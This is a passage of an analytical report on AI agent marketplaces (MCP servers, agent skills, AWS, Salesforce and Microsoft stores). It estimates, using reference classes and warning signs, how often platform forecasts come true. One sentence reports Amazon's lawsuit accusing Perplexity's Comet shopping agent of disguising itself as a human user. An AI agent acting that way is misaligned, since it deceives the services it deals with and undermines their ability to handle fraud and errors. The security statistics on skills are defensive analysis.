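MCP developers have one advantage over people who built for ChatGPT. OpenAI made ChatGPT developers rebuild their work twice in under three years. MCP also changed its rules in 2026, but its specification sets no date for retiring older versions, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026).

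### Libraries of agent skills

An agent skill is simpler than an MCP server. It is a folder that needs only a text file of instructions, though some skills also include scripts or reference documents. A company might write a skill that explains how it formats its quarterly report. To install it, a user copies the folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. The agent sees the skill's name and a short description at the start of each session, and opens the full instructions only when a request seems to match.

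Agent skills take little work to write, so their number has grown rapidly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compiles several earlier counts, and *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026), *SkillsBench* (2026) and *@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) add their own.

| Date | What the researchers counted | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | One marketplace, cited by Pandey and colleagues | 15,082 |
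| January 2026 | The same marketplace, cited by Pandey and colleagues | 73,193 |
| 5 February 2026 | The marketplace skills.sh, by Ling and colleagues | 40,285 |
| March 2026 | Unique skills on three platforms and GitHub, cited by Pandey and colleagues | 238,180 |
| After 7 April 2026 | All sources added together, in *SkillsBench* | 2,014,000 |
| July 2026 | Skills in 1,133 GitHub projects, by Yin and colleagues | 56,804 |

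The July count is lower than the spring counts because it covers fewer sources, not because skills disappeared. The largest total removes duplicates within each source but not across sources. A forecaster who compares these counts without checking what they cover could wrongly infer a boom or a collapse.

Novelty seems to have driven some of the growth. Listings on skills.sh rose from 2,179 to 40,285 in 20 days, with 8,857 added on 25 January alone. The open-source agent OpenClaw attracted record attention on GitHub that day and the next, and new listings slowed as the attention faded. Ling and colleagues also found that 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other. *SkillsBench* reports a daily peak of 33,692 new skills on 7 April.

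Ling and colleagues compared the skills people publish with the skills they install. Web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings and averaged 1,268 installations each, while skills for managing computer infrastructure made up 24% of listings and averaged 114. Multiplying the averages by the number of listings gives about 6.2 million installations, nearly 12% of them for web search. Software engineering as a whole had about 55% of listings and 50% of installations, so developers were not far wrong about what people wanted.

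These averages can't show how an ordinary skill did, because one very popular web-search skill could account for most of its category's installations and the study does not report medians. Installation counts also have the same weakness as MCP download counts. Ling and colleagues suggest that skills for handling local files or memory had few installations partly because agents can already do these things. If so, agents had begun to absorb the functions of skills within months.

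Yin and colleagues think that the number of useful skills has a hard limit. Each installed skill adds its description to the text the model reads with every message, and models follow instructions less reliably as that text grows and the instructions multiply. Yin and colleagues infer from research on these effects that an agent can reliably choose among fewer than 100 skills without being told which to use. When the agent overlooks a skill, the user gets no warning and may forget having installed it. Skill authors respond by writing longer descriptions full of trigger phrases, which makes the crowding worse.

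This argument needs caution, because Yin and colleagues inferred the limit from other research and promote their own way of loading skills by name. Better models may also raise the limit, and the App Store prospered even though people kept only a few of the apps they tried. But if the limit is anywhere near 100, most of the tens of thousands of public skills have to compete for places that a company may already have filled with its own.

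Skills also create a security problem that could slow their adoption. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, leaving out the most popular ones and those nobody used. Half could run commands on the user's computer, and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Their scan flagged about one in twenty as threats, though human reviewers had not finished checking those. Skill authors may list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of 6,061 did, and most of those lists were incomplete. The list also doesn't restrict what the skill can do. A company's security team therefore has to read a skill's whole folder before approving it, which is easier when a colleague wrote the skill.

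Earning money from public skills looks difficult because a skill is readable text that anyone who installs it can copy, as people copied custom GPTs. None of these studies reports what authors earn. A software company can still profit from publishing a free skill that teaches agents to use its paid product.

### Stores run by cloud and software companies

Business buyers have budgets, contracts and recurring tasks, so stores that serve them will probably avoid several of the problems that made consumer platforms fail. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, added a section for AI agents and tools to its software store, AWS Marketplace, in July 2025. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs the store, says in SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise agents drive AI growth in AWS Marketplace* (2026) that AWS expected 50 partners and had 900 at launch. A year later, he thought the number was "over 3,400".

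It is unclear whether the 3,400 counts partners or listings. Yanchyshyn seemed to be talking about partners, but Albertson (2026), in *Software growth*, calls them listings. One partner can have many listings, so the number of partners may have grown by much less than the figures suggest. Albertson was still giving the July number in December. Both articles belong to a series that AWS sponsors, and neither gives figures for sales, customers or active use. AWS appears to have published none for this section of its store.

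Agents can now also buy software. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) explains that an agent asked to build a website that needs a sign-in service can search for suppliers, review contract terms and check a supplier's security records. If the company has given the agent a budget and permission for that type of product, it can also start a trial or pay for a month without asking. Otherwise the purchase goes to a person. *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 30 November AWS added a checkout that lets American customers buy some products with an email address and a credit card, without an AWS account.

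A faster checkout solves only part of the problem. Shao cites a June 2026 survey by the review site G2 in which 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest delay after choosing a supplier. Adam Markowitz, head of the compliance company Drata, told Shao that one review can involve 50 to 60 requirements. Drata sells software that speeds up these reviews, so he has an interest in describing them as slow, but the survey also indicates that they delay purchases.

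Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, opened its AgentExchange store in March 2025 with more than 200 partners. In April 2026 it merged the store with its older app store and the one for Slack, which it owns. According to *Salesforce Unifies AppExchange, Slack Marketplace, and Agentforce Ecosystem Into Single AgentExchange Marketplace*, the combined catalogue had more than 10,000 Salesforce apps, 2,600 Slack apps and agents, and just over 1,000 agents, tools and MCP servers made for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. The Agentforce items made up only about one in thirteen, so using the total of more than 13,000 as a count of agents would greatly overstate their number. Salesforce also set up a $50 million fund for developers, similar to Slack's earlier $80 million fund for bot startups. Forrester's *Salesforce’s New AgentExchange Store* called the merger "an intelligent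 way to tidy things up", not a revolution.

Salesforce has disclosed more financial information than AWS, though mostly about its own product. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, passed $1.5 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026 (Faisal, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, 2026). In its next results, on 2 December, Salesforce left out that figure and instead reported 7.2 billion tasks, up from a recalculated 4 billion in the previous quarter. This count covers AI features as well as agents (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026). Task counts can rise sharply without customers paying more, so they are a weaker measure of demand than recurring revenue.

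Morgan Stanley reported in September that only a high single-digit percentage of customers had "actively scaled" Agentforce, according to *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026). The estimate probably came from Salesforce's partners, and the article doesn't define scaling. Neither this estimate nor the $1.5 billion figure measures what outside developers earned through AgentExchange, which is what the income claim is about.

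Microsoft merged its two business software stores into Microsoft Marketplace in September 2025 and said it had more than 3,000 AI apps and agents. That figure is again a count of supply, and it combines agents with other AI apps. Google Cloud opened an AI agent section in its marketplace the same year.

### What forecasters predict

Forecasts for agents are more precise than those made for Messenger bots. Gartner has published several with percentages and dates. In October 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated how much retail spending agents could handle, and software sellers have made their own predictions.

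| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Measure | Deadline | Can outsiders score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2025 | Companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects | Share of projects | End of 2027 | Partly, by survey, once somebody defines a project |
| Gartner, June 2025 | 33% of business applications will include agentic AI, up from under 1% in 2024 | Share of applications | 2028 | Only with an agreed list of applications |
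| Gartner, June 2025 | AI agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024 | Share of decisions | 2028 | No, since nobody counts such decisions |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of business applications will have task-specific agents, up from under 5% | Share of applications | End of 2026 | Only with an agreed list of applications |
| Gartner, October 2025 | Agents will act as intermediaries in 90% of purchasing between businesses, worth over $15 trillion | Share and value of purchases | 2028 | Partly, by survey, once somebody defines an intermediary |
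| McKinsey, October 2025 | Agents could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide | Revenue | 2030 | No: "could" and "up to" allow any smaller result |
| Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance company Vanta, November 2026, quoted by Shao | A human will always be involved in software deals of $1 million or more | Individual purchases | None | Only if it is wrong, since one exception would disprove it |

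Gartner's forecast for the end of 2026 is the first to fall due. It seems inconsistent with Gartner's forecast from two months earlier, which expected only 33% of applications to include agentic AI by 2028. Gartner may have meant different things by "agentic AI" and "task-specific agents", in which case the share of applications that qualify depends on the definition. In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did. Counting every product with "agent" in its name would give a much higher share than applying Gartner's stricter standard.

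The 40% forecast is about supply. A software company can add an agent to its application without many customers using it, as the Morgan Stanley estimate for Salesforce suggests. The forecast that companies will cancel 40% of their projects is a better guide to repeat use, and it is pessimistic. Both forecasts could come true, because software companies can keep adding agents while their customers abandon projects.

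The $15 trillion forecast is far larger than anything yet measured. In July 2026 Yanchyshyn said that the world was "pretty close" to agents making purchases, and four months later AWS let them do so in its own store. AWS thus fulfilled this modest prediction itself, but it has not said how many purchases agents have made. When Salesforce launched AgentExchange, it told developers about a "$6 trillion digital labor market", but that figure has no date and isn't a forecast of AgentExchange's sales.

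### Who lets agents in

Several of these forecasts assume that agents can reach the services people want them to use. Access through MCP usually depends on someone choosing to offer a server, often the company that owns the service. An agent with a browser can visit websites without asking their owners, and some owners object.

Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising the shopping agent in its Comet browser as a human user. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Both sides have a reasonable case. A customer could ask a friend to place an order, but a shop that can't recognise agents will struggle to handle fraud, mistaken orders and returns. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, because it earns money from advertising to people who browse its site. United Airlines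 has since said it will also block agents.

If many website owners block outside agents, agents will have to rely on connections that the owners provide, and the owners will decide which agents may use them. That would protect companies with popular services, hurt independent developers whose tools work on other companies' websites, and make the larger spending forecasts harder to reach. If courts or customers force sites to accept agents, general-purpose browser tools will become more useful and registries of special connections will matter less. Independent developers might gain little either way.

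Salesforce has chosen to open its software to outside agents. In September 2026 it presented Claudeforce, which makes that software available inside Anthropic's assistant Claude through an MCP server and 37 agent skills for sales work, so customers no longer have to build the connection themselves. According to the investment bank TD Cowen, 40 customers were in a private pilot, and a wider test was open to as many as 1,000. But the investment firm KeyBanc asked whether Salesforce or Anthropic would make more money from the arrangement, and Morgan Stanley warned that Salesforce could end up as a less valuable background system. Retailers raised the same worry about handing their checkout to ChatGPT.

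## How often platform forecasts come true

The several published numbers that people often quote as failure rates for platforms in general don't measure programmes like Alexa skills or the GPT Store. The cases described so far give a closer base rate for launches like agent marketplaces, though a very uncertain one.

### Published failure counts

The best-known count comes from David Yoffie, Annabelle Gawer and Michael Cusumano, who found 43 successful platform companies and 209 that failed between 1995 and 2015. According to Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog summary of their book, 174 of the failures were transaction platforms (which match buyers with sellers), 21 were innovation platforms (on which other firms build), and 14 were both. The failed platforms lasted a median of three years and an average of 4.9. Web browsers, ride-sharing services and business-to-business marketplaces typically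 lasted less than three years, according to Eastwood.

Yoffie, Gawer and Cusumano chose their successful and failed platforms in different ways, so the 83% of their sample that failed (209 of 252) is not the failure rate for platforms in general. They took the 43 successes from the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. For the failures, they looked for as many American platforms as possible that had competed with those 43, as they explain in an article reprinted in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. The sample leaves out profitable platforms too small for the Forbes list and startups that closed before anyone noticed them.

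The two gaps affect the failure share in opposite directions. If 200 modest survivors are missing, the share falls to 46%. If the search found only half of the failures, the share rises to 91%. The search does seem to have missed many failures. *The Dead Platform Graveyard* (Constantinou, 2012) listed 26 dead or nearly dead platforms for mobile phones alone, more than the 21 failed innovation platforms that Yoffie and his co-authors found in all industries over 20 years. The lists are not fully comparable, since most of Constantinou's platforms were software for phone makers and some were not American.

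The BCG Henderson Institute's figure of under 15% is better supported, because the same study counted successes and failures among 57 ecosystems in 11 sectors. *How Business Ecosystems Rise (and Often Fall)*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that about half never reached a 50% share of their market. Another quarter won a large majority, 80% on average, and lost at least half of it within seven years, as Netscape's browser did. One in ten still had a large but shrinking share. The remaining ecosystems, at most eight, had kept a dominant share for 23 years on average.

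Success in this study therefore means lasting dominance, and only one ecosystem at a time can hold more than half of a market. If each of the 11 sectors had been a single market with one permanent winner, the success rate would have been 11 out of 57, or 19%. The study covered several geographic markets, so the real maximum was probably higher, but a low rate was likely however good the ecosystems were. The rate rises to about 25% if leaders that had begun to slip count as successes, and to 65% if every ecosystem that still existed counts.

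The 15% figure has since been restated as an 85% failure rate. BCG's *Why Do Most Business Ecosystems Fail* assumes that 60% of the $100 billion a year in venture capital goes into platforms and ecosystems, applies the 85%, and concludes that investors lose more than $50 billion a year. But ecosystems that fall short of lasting dominance, such as Uber, one of the study's slipping leaders, haven't necessarily lost their investors' money.

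For the same article, BCG studied more than 100 failed ecosystems, which had existed for 6.8 years on average. Another BCG article describes 110 that began and ended between 1974 and 2020. Samples like these can show how long failing ecosystems last and what went wrong, but not how often ecosystems fail, because they include only failures.

All these studies also count whole companies or whole ecosystems, whereas Facebook Platform and Alexa skills were programmes inside very successful companies. Facebook later cut off most of what it had offered app developers in 2007 but remained one of the most valuable companies in the world, so a count of companies would record it as a success.

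### Scoring the cases

The table below scores eight cases on the five claims. A claim gets a "yes" only if it held for outside developers or businesses in general, not just for a few very successful ones. The count excludes claims that forecasters did not make about a case.

| Case | Reach | Supply | Repeat use | Income | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Platform, 2007 | Yes | Yes | No, except for some games | No, except for a few firms | No |
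| App Store, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not forecast |
| Alexa skills, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Messenger bots, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| WeChat mini programs, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly from other sales | No |
| 2023 plugins | No, paying subscribers only | Unclear | No | No | Not forecast |
| Public GPT Store, 2024 | Yes | Yes, but most were never updated | Probably not | No | No |
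| Instant Checkout, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Came true** | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| **(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)** | 80% | 78% | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| **90% range** | 57–96% | 53–95% | 10–55% | 10–55% | 1–35% |

The second-to-last row applies the rule of succession. The last row gives the range that holds the middle 90% of the probability after we start with every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely and update on the cases. Eight cases can establish little. For repeat use, they are consistent with a true success rate of either one in ten or one in two.

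Even so, the first two claims came true much more often than the last three. Platform owners with a popular product usually kept their audience and attracted plenty of developers. Forecasters went wrong when they assumed that this would lead to regular use. Forecasts of repeat use and income both came true for the App Store and mini programs and both failed for the other six, so a forecaster who gets repeat use right will probably get income right too.

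Several of these grades are debatable, and changing one moves the base rate noticeably. If the large share of Facebook's users who opened some app every month counts as repeat use, the score becomes three of eight and the estimate rises to 40%. Nobody has published what a typical App Store or mini program developer earns, so the two "yes" grades for income are based on developers having kept building for both platforms for years. A strict grader would mark both "unclear", which leaves income at zero of six and lowers the estimate to 13%.

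The way the cases were chosen is a bigger problem than the grades. The App Store and mini programs were included because they succeeded, and most of the others because they disappointed people. Choosing two successes and six disappointments produces a success rate near 25%, whatever the true rate is. The 83% figure has the same fault, and the 90% ranges don't allow for it because they assume the cases are a fair sample. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of attempts to turn a popular product into a platform for outside developers, so the 30% is only a starting point.

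The cases are not independent either, because OpenAI ran three of the eight programmes and Facebook two, and a company may repeat its own mistakes. Counting each owner once leaves five cases with two successes, and the rule of succession then gives a 43% probability of repeat use.

### How long the programmes lasted

Owners closed or replaced most of the programmes that disappointed. The table gives the date each owner ended its programme or withdrew something developers relied on.

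| Programme | Opened | What the owner did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Platform | May 2007 | Cut existing apps off from data about users' friends, April 2015 | 7 years 11 months |
| App Store | July 2008 | Still open | More than 18 years |
| Alexa skills | 2015 | Ended payments and hosting credits, June 2024 | About 9 years |
| Messenger bots | April 2016 | Added fixed menus and let developers turn off typing, about March 2017 | 11 months to the redesign |
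| WeChat mini programs | January 2017 | Still open | Nearly 10 years |
| 2023 plugins | March 2023 | Replaced them with custom GPTs, April 2024 | 13 months |
| Custom GPTs | November 2023 | Plans to retire them on 11 December 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| Instant Checkout | September 2025 | Removed it, March 2026 | 5 months |

Excluding Messenger, which Facebook redesigned but did not close, the five programmes that ended or lost their main support lasted a median of about three years. That matches the median for the 209 failed platforms, but with only five programmes this could easily be a coincidence. The dates also involve some judgement. For many developers, the real end came when Facebook stopped delivering app notifications in March 2010, under three years after the launch.

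OpenAI has replaced its programmes much faster than Facebook or Amazon did. Its three programmes lasted about a year and a half on average, and none will have reached four years. A forecast of who will earn money in one of its stores in 2031 therefore has to allow for the chance that the store won't exist by then, or that developers will have had to rebuild everything for a successor.

Seven of the eight programmes were still running after 12 months; the exception was Instant Checkout. BCG found that seven in ten of the failed ecosystems it studied got past the launch phase, and even those that failed at launch lasted a median of 3.5 years. Owners can keep a disappointing programme open for a long time, so its survival is weak evidence that a forecast is coming true.

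### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Researchers have checked technology forecasts in general much more thoroughly than forecasts about platforms. The largest check discussed here began as a study for the Pentagon that the consulting firm the Tauri Group finished in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing.

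*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only time horizon and method had a significant effect on accuracy. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the reasons couldn't be determined from the data.

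Much of this record does not apply to forecasts of platform shifts. The analysts excluded statements too vague to check, so they would have left out "bots are the new apps." A forecast can also contain numbers without using a quantitative method. The voice-shopping forecasts of 2016 and 2018 were full of numbers, but there was hardly any data on past voice purchases to extrapolate from.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. In platform forecasts, by contrast, nearly all the bad misses were too optimistic, except that Steve Jobs and one of the two analysts underestimated the App Store, and early doubts about mini programs proved wrong. The optimism is probably because many of the forecasters were selling the platform, investing in it or building on it.

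Older forecasts show how much the wording of the question matters. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely. But about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were correct. The futurist behind the blog Andy Hinesight graded all 100 again, trying to be strict, and got similar results.

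The 80% figure is less encouraging for platforms than it looks, because the question was only whether an innovation would occur. Voice assistants, chatbots and AI agents all exist. The forecasts in the table failed later, because they also depended on people using the products regularly and developers earning a living from them.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used sales as the test, which is closer to what a platform forecast predicts. He checked the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine Technology Review had picked over the years. Only four of them had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked also passed that level, and three of those had sales above $100 billion. Funk thinks the magazine paid too much attention to advances in science.

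Some forecasters have done much better than this. In 2001 a panel of medical experts predicted innovations in Alzheimer's and heart disease over the next 20 years. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reports that a second panel in 2017 judged 15 of the 17 predictions to be close or right in direction. The first panel also missed three breakthroughs. These experts were answering set questions and weren't launching a product, which may have helped. But "right in direction" is a lenient standard, and a 2014 prediction that half of all searches would use speech or images would also meet it.

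### The hype cycle

When a new platform disappoints, its supporters often say that this is normal and that success comes later. They are usually thinking of the hype cycle, a curve Gartner has published since 1995, in which a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs gradually to wide and productive use. If most technologies followed this curve, disappointment would give some reason to expect later success.

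Most platform forecasts don't seem to come true. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts. According to TechRecipe, the charts covered more than 200 technologies, and only a few followed the curve as predicted. The 1995 chart showed speech recognition as close to maturity, but it took decades longer. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies.

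In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. The remaining four in ten or so give a useful base rate for judging claims that a failed launch was merely early, as payment analysts said of Instant Checkout. At that rate, a forecaster shouldn't dismiss such a claim, but recovery is less likely than not.

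These figures are uncertain because Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement, and reviewers also use judgement to decide whether it followed the curve. Reviewers can reach opposite conclusions. TechRecipe lists cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that behaved as Gartner predicted. The Economist describes cloud computing as rising in a fairly straight line with no bust, and uses home 3D printing as an example of a technology that never recovered.

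### Are agents a different kind of case?

The argument over agent marketplaces is mostly about which earlier platforms to compare them with. Sceptics compare them with Alexa skills, Messenger bots and the GPT Store. Optimists say those cases are of little use for forecasting, either because the technology now works or because agents do something that earlier platforms didn't.

The technological argument has merit. Messenger's bots often misunderstood simple requests, whereas agents now carry out long, multi-step tasks, and downloads of MCP servers have grown quickly. Language ability, at least, has changed enough to meet Beck's test for departing from a base rate.

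But the GPT Store partly tested this argument, and most public GPTs got almost no use even though ChatGPT understood what people wanted. This shows that understanding people isn't enough. Optimists can fairly reply that most of these GPTs were only saved instructions and could not act on outside services, so the store is weaker evidence about software that can also complete tasks. Instant Checkout came closer to completing tasks for people and also failed, but shoppers had to confirm each step.

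Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about platform economics, thinks it is a mistake to see a consumer's agent as the next super-app, a new place where people go to reach the same offers (*Agents*, 2026). He distinguishes a new "locus of aggregation" from a new "mechanism of coordination". An app store is a locus of aggregation because it gathers people in one place and shows them a fixed list. Agents could become a mechanism of coordination if buyers and sellers both had them.

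In Choudary's example, a traveller would leave a day earlier to get a nonstop flight, wants a late hotel checkout, and would switch hotel chains for a much better room. Her agent has these preferences, but today it can only search published fares and room types. If the hotel also had an agent, with data on expected occupancy and the revenue each room needed to bring in, the two agents could agree on an unpublished offer. Choudary expects similar changes in hiring and in purchasing between businesses. On this view, the record of app directories is the wrong evidence for forecasting agent marketplaces.

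Choudary acknowledges a weakness in applying this to the present, because most agents represent only one side of a market and sellers still respond with catalogues, product feeds and fixed prices. After feedback from employers, the job site Indeed briefly paused the automatic mode of an agent that applies for jobs on people's behalf. The agent marketplaces of 2026 are still mainly directories of tools, so for now they belong with the older cases, even if his argument about what comes next is right.

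His argument also leads to a reference class with a worse record. If agents are a new way of bringing buyers and sellers together, the natural comparison is with transaction platforms. Yoffie, Gawer and Cusumano counted 25 successes and 174 failures among those, against 18 successes and 21 failures among innovation platforms. These ratios have the same bias as the 83%, but they give no reason to think that changing how markets coordinate is easier than running an app store. Business-to-business purchasing is an especially awkward example. According to BCG, many companies built online marketplaces for car parts, paper and chemicals around 2000, and most failed. Industrial buyers already knew their suppliers well, and suppliers had little reason to join a system that mainly pushed down their prices. Sellers might be just as reluctant to let their agents bargain with a buyer's agent that compares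 every rival at once.

*6 Reasons Platforms Fail* (Parker, Van Alstyne and Choudary, 2016) argues that for every successful platform many more struggle or disappear, because managers misunderstand how platforms work. If that is the cause, owners who have studied the old mistakes should succeed more often than earlier owners did. But OpenAI had the histories of Facebook, Alexa and Messenger to learn from in 2023, and its first two programmes still went wrong in similar ways.

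The next table shows how the choice affects the estimate for repeat use, the claim that the earlier forecasts most often got wrong.

| Reference class | Repeat use came true | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | 2 of 8 | 30% | 10–55% |
| Conversational platforms: Alexa skills, Messenger bots and OpenAI's three programmes | 0 of 5 | 14% | 1–39% |
| Only OpenAI's three, since the language technology worked | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1–53% |
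| Custom GPTs that companies made for their own staff | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22–97% |
| Nothing is comparable | 0 of 0 | 50% | 5–95% |

Narrowing the class from five cases to three raises the estimate by six points, even though every case in both classes failed. The rule adds two imaginary cases, which count for more when there are fewer real ones. The increase from dropping Alexa and Messenger is therefore not evidence for optimism.

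The last row matters most in this dispute because anyone who says that agents are unlike anything before them has to set aside past successes, such as the App Store and WeChat, along with the failures. That leaves a forecast of 50%. To justify a higher one, an optimist needs evidence about agent marketplaces themselves, such as the share of people who still use a tool in the second week, and no owner has published that figure.

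The fourth row is the most encouraging, but it rests on one case, graded only "probably right". In that case, employees made tools for colleagues, so it supports a forecast that companies will use agents regularly, but gives little support to a forecast that strangers will come to a store and pay outside developers for them.

A forecaster can combine reference classes by weighting them. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that agent marketplaces will behave like the five conversational platforms and a 30% chance that nothing is comparable. Her estimate is 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 25%. At even weights it is 32%. If she gives the conversational platforms half the weight, her estimate can't exceed 57%, even if she is certain that a new kind of platform would succeed. Even with that certainty, she would have to give the conversational platforms a weight of less than an eighth to reach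 the 90% confidence of a typical launch day.

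## Warning signs, tested on the cases

A forecast should start from a base rate and then adjust for evidence about the platform itself. Many things went wrong before the failures and can look like warnings in hindsight. A warning sign is useful only if it appears early and is uncommon among successful platforms. Of eight plausible signs, only three separate the failed cases from the App Store and WeChat's mini programs even moderately well.

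### Why early repeat use matters more than early supply

In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out how a new communications service could fail even if most people would like it. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, argues that Rohlfs's model suits internet services better than goods like video recorders, because people can easily leave an internet service at any time.

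Suppose a service costs each user 16 cents a week, in money or effort, and is worth more to everyone as more people use it. If the whole population used it, its weekly value to different people would range evenly from nothing to $1. If a quarter used it, the range would be from nothing to 25 cents, and 36% of the population would find it worth more than 16 cents, so more people would join. The share would then rise to 56%, 71% and 78%, and settle at 80%. If only 18% use the service at the start, just 11% find it worth the cost, so others leave and soon nobody uses it. The threshold between growth and collapse is 20%.

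If the launch attracts 25% of people but three in ten of them leave before anyone new joins, 17.5% remain and the service collapses, even though neither the product nor its price has changed. Rohlfs saw that the outcome can depend on whether new people join before the early users give up. This is the main reason to watch early repeat use.

If the weekly cost is above 25 cents, no launch can last, however large, even though three-quarters of people would find the service worth more than 25 cents if everyone used it. Ten Kate and Niels make the same point about two-sided platforms. The threshold depends on prices, so an owner can lower it to the platform's current size by charging less or paying people to join.

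In *Platform Economics*, Evans (2011) uses Evans and Schmalensee's *Failure to Launch* model to argue that a platform's two sides have to grow roughly in step, and that a platform with too many members on one side and too few on the other fails quickly. The GPT Store was far out of balance from the start, with 3 million custom GPTs and few conversations in most of them.

Early supply is a poor guide because abandoned listings stay in the directory, while users who leave drop out of the active count immediately. A store that 100,000 new people try every week has about 103,000 active users if 3% of users return from each week to the next, and a million if 90% return. Two such stores could have the same number of listings, but when newcomers stop coming, the one with 3% retention loses 97% of its users in a week and the other loses 10%.

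Neither the owner nor an outsider can see where the threshold is. As ten Kate and Niels point out, an owner learns how people respond near the platform's current size and has little idea how they would respond at a much larger one. But the owner can measure repeat use at any size.

Evans, in *How Long Does a New Platform Have to Ignite or Fizzle*, estimates that platform founders have about 18 to 24 months to reach critical mass, but calls the figure "totally subjective". It fits the cases fairly well. The App Store and mini programs both drew heavy use within a year, while Alexa skills were still losing nearly all their new users almost two years after launch.

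### Eight signs

The table gives the date when outsiders could first see each sign. The brackets show how much time was left before the owner closed or cut back the programme, based on the dates given earlier.

| Sign | Failed cases that showed it | App Store or WeChat? | Likelihood ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low second-week retention for a typical listing | Facebook, January 2008 (7 years 3 months); Alexa, January 2017 (7 years 5 months); Messenger, August 2016 (7 months); 2023 plugins, June 2023 (10 months) | Both | 1.1 |
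| Owner reports listings but not use | Alexa, February 2017 (7 years 4 months); Messenger, July 2016 (8 months); GPT Store, January 2024 (2 years 11 months) | Neither | 2.7 |
| Late or subsidised developer pay | Alexa, 2017 (about 7 years); Messenger, April 2016 (11 months); 2023 plugins, March 2023 (13 months); GPT Store, March 2024 (2 years 8 months) | Neither | 2.5 |
| No distribution outside the store | Alexa, 2015 (about 9 years); Messenger, mid-2016 (about 8 months); 2023 plugins, March 2023 (13 months) | WeChat, for under three months | 2.0 |
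| Absorption by the owner's product | Facebook, October 2007 (7 years 6 months); Alexa, early 2017 (about 7 years); 2023 plugins, June 2023 (10 months); GPT Store, late 2023 (about 3 years) | App Store, from 2008 | 1.3 |
| Rule changes that cut reach | Facebook, by October 2007 (7 years 6 months) | App Store, for one kind of app, in 2019 | 1.0 |
| Partners announced but not live | Instant Checkout, February 2026 (1 month) | Neither | 1.0 |
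| High usage concentration | Facebook, October 2007 (7 years 6 months); GPT Store, February 2024 (2 years 10 months) | Probably both | 1.0 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the share of failures that showed the sign divided by the share of successes that did. A ratio of 1 means the sign does not help distinguish failures from successes. Because the counts are tiny, each calculation applies the rule of succession, which adds one to the number of cases showing the sign and two to the total in each group. Four of the six failures had late or subsidised pay, which becomes 5 in 8, or 62.5%. Neither success did, which becomes 1 in 4, or 25%, so the ratio is 2.5. The calculations leave out cases where nobody published the relevant data, and do not count WeChat's early lack of distribution or Apple's 2019 restrictions, because these were brief or narrow.

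These ratios make the warning signs look more reliable than they are, because the author chose the signs with hindsight. The lead times for Facebook and Alexa were also long more because their owners were patient than because the signals were good. Someone who read VoiceLabs' retention figures in January 2017 and bet that Amazon would soon stop supporting skill makers would have waited more than seven years for that to happen.

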